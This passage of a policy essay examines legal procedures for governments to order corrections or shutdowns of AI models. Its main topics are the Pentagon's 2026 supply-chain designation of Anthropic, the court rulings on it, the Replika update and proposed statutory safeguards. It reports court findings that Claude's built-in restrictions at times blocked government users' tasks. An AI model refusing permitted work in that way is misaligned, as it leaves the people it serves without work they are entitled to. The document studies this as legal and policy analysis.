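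Costly rules can also benefit large companies by burdening their smaller competitors more. If every release needs a $2 million independent test, each test costs a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.01% of that revenue, but costs a company with $20 million 10%. Exempting small companies would remove that burden but could leave a dangerous model untested, so it might be better for a public body to pay for their tests.

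A mechanism for stopping AI models is a tempting target for attackers. In 2004 and 2005, intruders took over the functions in Vodafone Greece's network meant for lawful police wiretaps and listened to the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people. A government switch connected to every major model could let an enemy disable hospitals and power companies that rely on them, all at once. Officials can instead send an order to the provider, whose staff confirm that it is genuine and then need two people to carry it out. This takes a little longer but leaves no government system from which an attacker could stop several companies' models.

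Censorship is harder to prevent by technical means, because the same filter can block instructions for a weapon or criticism of a president. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might break consumer protection law. China's rules openly require providers to correct political content. A statute that listed the harms it covers and excluded opinions would help, but "misleading" and "unsafe" can be read broadly, so courts would still have to decide which outputs fall under the statute.

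Governments can also use a safety power to punish a company they dislike, or spare one they favour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell punishment from a security decision.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,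 argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance. The Pentagon did not want a supplier to have a veto over military operations.

Both positions were reasonable in a contract negotiation. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, and a company may refuse to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

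On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and an essential supplier.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that he had no statutory authority to order this. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to the R Street Institute, no American company had received this label before.

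Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
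| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come first | Could come afterwards |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2-1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The Pentagon had warned in a four-page risk memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems. It can only train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

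The memo's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

The appeals court in Washington had already refused to pause the other designation in April. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that restrictions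 built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. The California order describes one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Katsas also relied on a dispute about a military operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, and the Pentagon took this as a sign that the company might disable the software. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

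### When the ability to correct counts as a risk

Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The court accepted a provider's ability to change future versions of its model as part of a security risk, even though the company could not change the copies already in use.

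A regulator that orders a provider to repair a deployed model relies on the provider's ability to change it. A military customer may see that ability as a threat, because a provider that can remove a dangerous function can also remove one the customer needs. The provider can keep the ability without threatening the customer if the customer tests each new version and can refuse it, as the Pentagon did with Claude. But refusing a version also means refusing any repair in it, so a regulator would need to address its order to the customer as well.

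The ruling could reach well beyond Anthropic, since every provider trains restrictions into its models. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that even without a kill switch, the Pentagon would still worry that "the model is unpredictable". Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) notes that Claude is not the only opaque model. But the majority tied its decision to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, so the ability to retrain a model is probably not enough by itself.

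Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. She thought the first items limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, whereas the majority took it to include openly building a restriction into a product. The majority has a good point that Congress wrote "any person" rather than "adversary". But Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, and it would stop the government from treating an open disagreement over terms as sabotage.

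CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, so its concern is unsurprising, but Henderson raised it too. Any company that replaced Anthropic would know that refusing the Pentagon's terms could bring the same label.

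On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The request was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample. The designation remains in force while the request is pending.

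### Notice, proportionality and review

Both courts agreed that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing at some point. American judges decide when a hearing must take place by weighing three things: the private interest at stake, the chance of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest in acting without them. An emergency can justify delaying the hearing until after the order. Otherwise the government must first explain its reasons and allow a reply. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The government had to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company answer it.

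Anthropic's case shows why a chance to reply can matter. If Michael had shown the company his memo, its engineers could have explained that they could not access the Pentagon's copies of Claude. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, 16 days after the designation, and Hegseth rejected Anthropic's objections on June 3. The appeals court accepted this as a fair hearing. But Hegseth had written on February 27 that his decision was "final", so an official with no part in the dispute would have been a more convincing judge of the objections.

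Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, requires that a measure be capable of achieving its aim, go no further than necessary, and not do more harm than the aim justifies. American law has no general equivalent for government orders, but both supply-chain laws require a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the California case, the Pentagon replied that this would not address contractors' use of Claude in their military work. The Pentagon could have forbidden that use without labelling the company a security risk.

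Judicial review is the main protection when officials judge their own decisions, but some laws restrict it. Congress exempted the 2018 export control law from the statute companies usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but it cannot bring the ordinary claim that a decision was arbitrary. A new law on AI models could allow that claim and require a judge to hear an urgent challenge within days.

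### Whether a model's answers are protected speech

The First Amendment restricts what American governments can order, but courts have not settled how it applies to a model. Both Anthropic rulings concerned the company's own public statements, so they don't decide whether Claude's answers are speech.

In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered a suit by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide after using chatbots from Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' answers. Conway said she was not prepared to treat the answers as speech at that stage of the case, and let most of the claims proceed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

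A provider has better arguments about its design choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company makes an expressive choice when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. Anthropic could make a similar argument about the principles it trains into Claude. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that this might not hold if a company let an AI decide for itself what to remove. A model gives many answers that nobody at the company chose or foresaw.

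Courts may also have to decide whether the First Amendment protects a model's weights. Appeal courts have held since 2000 that it covers source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. But in 2001 a court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are probably closer to the DVD program, since hardly anyone can read ideas from them.

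The purpose of an order is therefore likely to matter more than whether courts classify every model answer as speech. An order requiring a provider to isolate its test computers hardly affects expression. An order to stop giving instructions for making a toxic gas restricts information, but the government has a strong reason and could define the target narrowly. An order to stop criticising the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional. Even if the model has no rights of its own, its users have a right to receive information, and the provider has a right not to promote the government's opinions.

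### What a correction can cost users

Replika is a companion chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka. On February 2, 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people, and the lack of age checks and of a valid legal basis for using children's data.

Within days, users around the world found that their companions had started rejecting erotic conversations. Many said their companion's whole personality had become cold. Moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

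The timing suggests the order may have influenced Luka, but does not prove it. The Garante had not asked for erotic conversation to end, and its order covered only Italy. Luka also had other reasons to act, since some users had complained in January about unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot. The company described the change as a safety measure.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt the update had replaced their companion with a different one, and those who felt this more strongly tended to mourn more and value the new version less. In further surveys, users of AI companions reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. People who post on forums may be more attached than most users, and surveys cannot show how long the distress lasted. Still, the findings are good evidence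 that changing a model's behaviour can hurt people even when they lose no data and the service stays online.

A regulator should still act when a companion chatbot is harmful. If the danger is to children, an age check might protect them without changing the chatbot for adults, though adults would have to prove their age. When a wider change is necessary, the regulator can require the provider to make it gradually. The regulator should also ask how the provider plans to comply, because the provider may choose a cruder change than the order requires.

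### Proposals for a lawful procedure

In June 2026, days before the government restricted Fable 5, Amodei published an essay on AI policy. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei argued the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks in light of an outside assessment. Amodei also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". A large company like Anthropic can afford such assessments more easily than a small rival. But the proposal would also have let the government block Anthropic's own models, and the outside assessment would have been a check on officials.

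Rozenshtein thinks Congress must provide standards and a process if the government is going to switch models on and off. The R Street Institute, which is more hostile to such powers, objects that Commerce used its export powers against one disfavoured company without published criteria, and that any later administration could use them against any company it found inconvenient. It also notes that Commerce imposed something close to compulsory licensing days after the president had ruled it out.

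In 2026 the United States government shut down an AI model even though the country had no licensing law for such models. Critics of licensing are right that a permanent power can outlast the officials who first use it well, but refusing to pass a statute does not prevent officials from having that power. A statute would help only if it replaced the powers officials improvise without one, because otherwise they could choose whichever law had the fewest safeguards.

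The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The case for a ban is that nobody may be able to correct a superintelligent system after its release. A general rule with clear terms also gives officials less room to favour one company than case-by-case orders do. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). If the list of traits is that broad, officials would again have to choose whom to pursue.

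### A checklist for correction orders

The more an order burdens users, the more proof it should need. The chance that the fault is real has to exceed C/H, where C is the daily loss the order causes users and H is the daily harm it would prevent. If H is 1,000, a filter with a C of 50 is worthwhile when the chance exceeds 5%, while a complete shutdown with a C of 800 needs a chance above 80%. If H were 100,000, the shutdown would need a chance above only 0.8%. A small chance of catastrophe can therefore justify drastic action, as defenders of emergency powers argue. But officials could justify almost any order by naming a large enough disaster, so they need evidence of the size of the harm as well as its probability.

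A time limit reduces the expected loss from a mistaken shutdown. Suppose a shutdown has a 40% chance of being mistaken, and the expected loss from error is 320 units a day. The total is 4,480 units if the shutdown lasts 14 days and 28,800 if it lasts 90.

The table turns these points into a possible procedure. The deadlines are suggestions and would need adjusting to the danger.

| Safeguard | Possible rule |
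|---|---|
| Trigger | A specific fault in a named model that threatens a harm listed in the statute; no orders against political opinions |
| Standard of proof | Credible, repeatable evidence for a short emergency order; stronger evidence for a lasting or more costly one |
| Time limit | An emergency order ends after 14 days unless an independent judge or tribunal extends it |
| Appeal | Reasons with the order, a hearing within 3 days and a ruling within 10, with power to suspend the order |
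| Equal treatment | The same test on comparable models, and a written explanation if officials act against only one |
| Publication | The order and reasons within 7 days, leaving out details that would help attackers; later, the test results and the terms for lifting the order |

Equal treatment must still allow officials to act on a dangerous model before they have tested every competitor, because otherwise it would stay in use during the tests. They could test the others before asking to extend the order. They might also have good reason to treat similar models differently, for example if one has a thousand times as many users.

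Secrecy is sometimes necessary, since publishing a way around a safeguard would help attackers. Officials can still describe the threat in general terms. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have ended speculation about its motives by explaining the danger, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might have the same fault. A judge could see the technical evidence in private, with a lawyer or expert cleared to challenge it on the provider's behalf.
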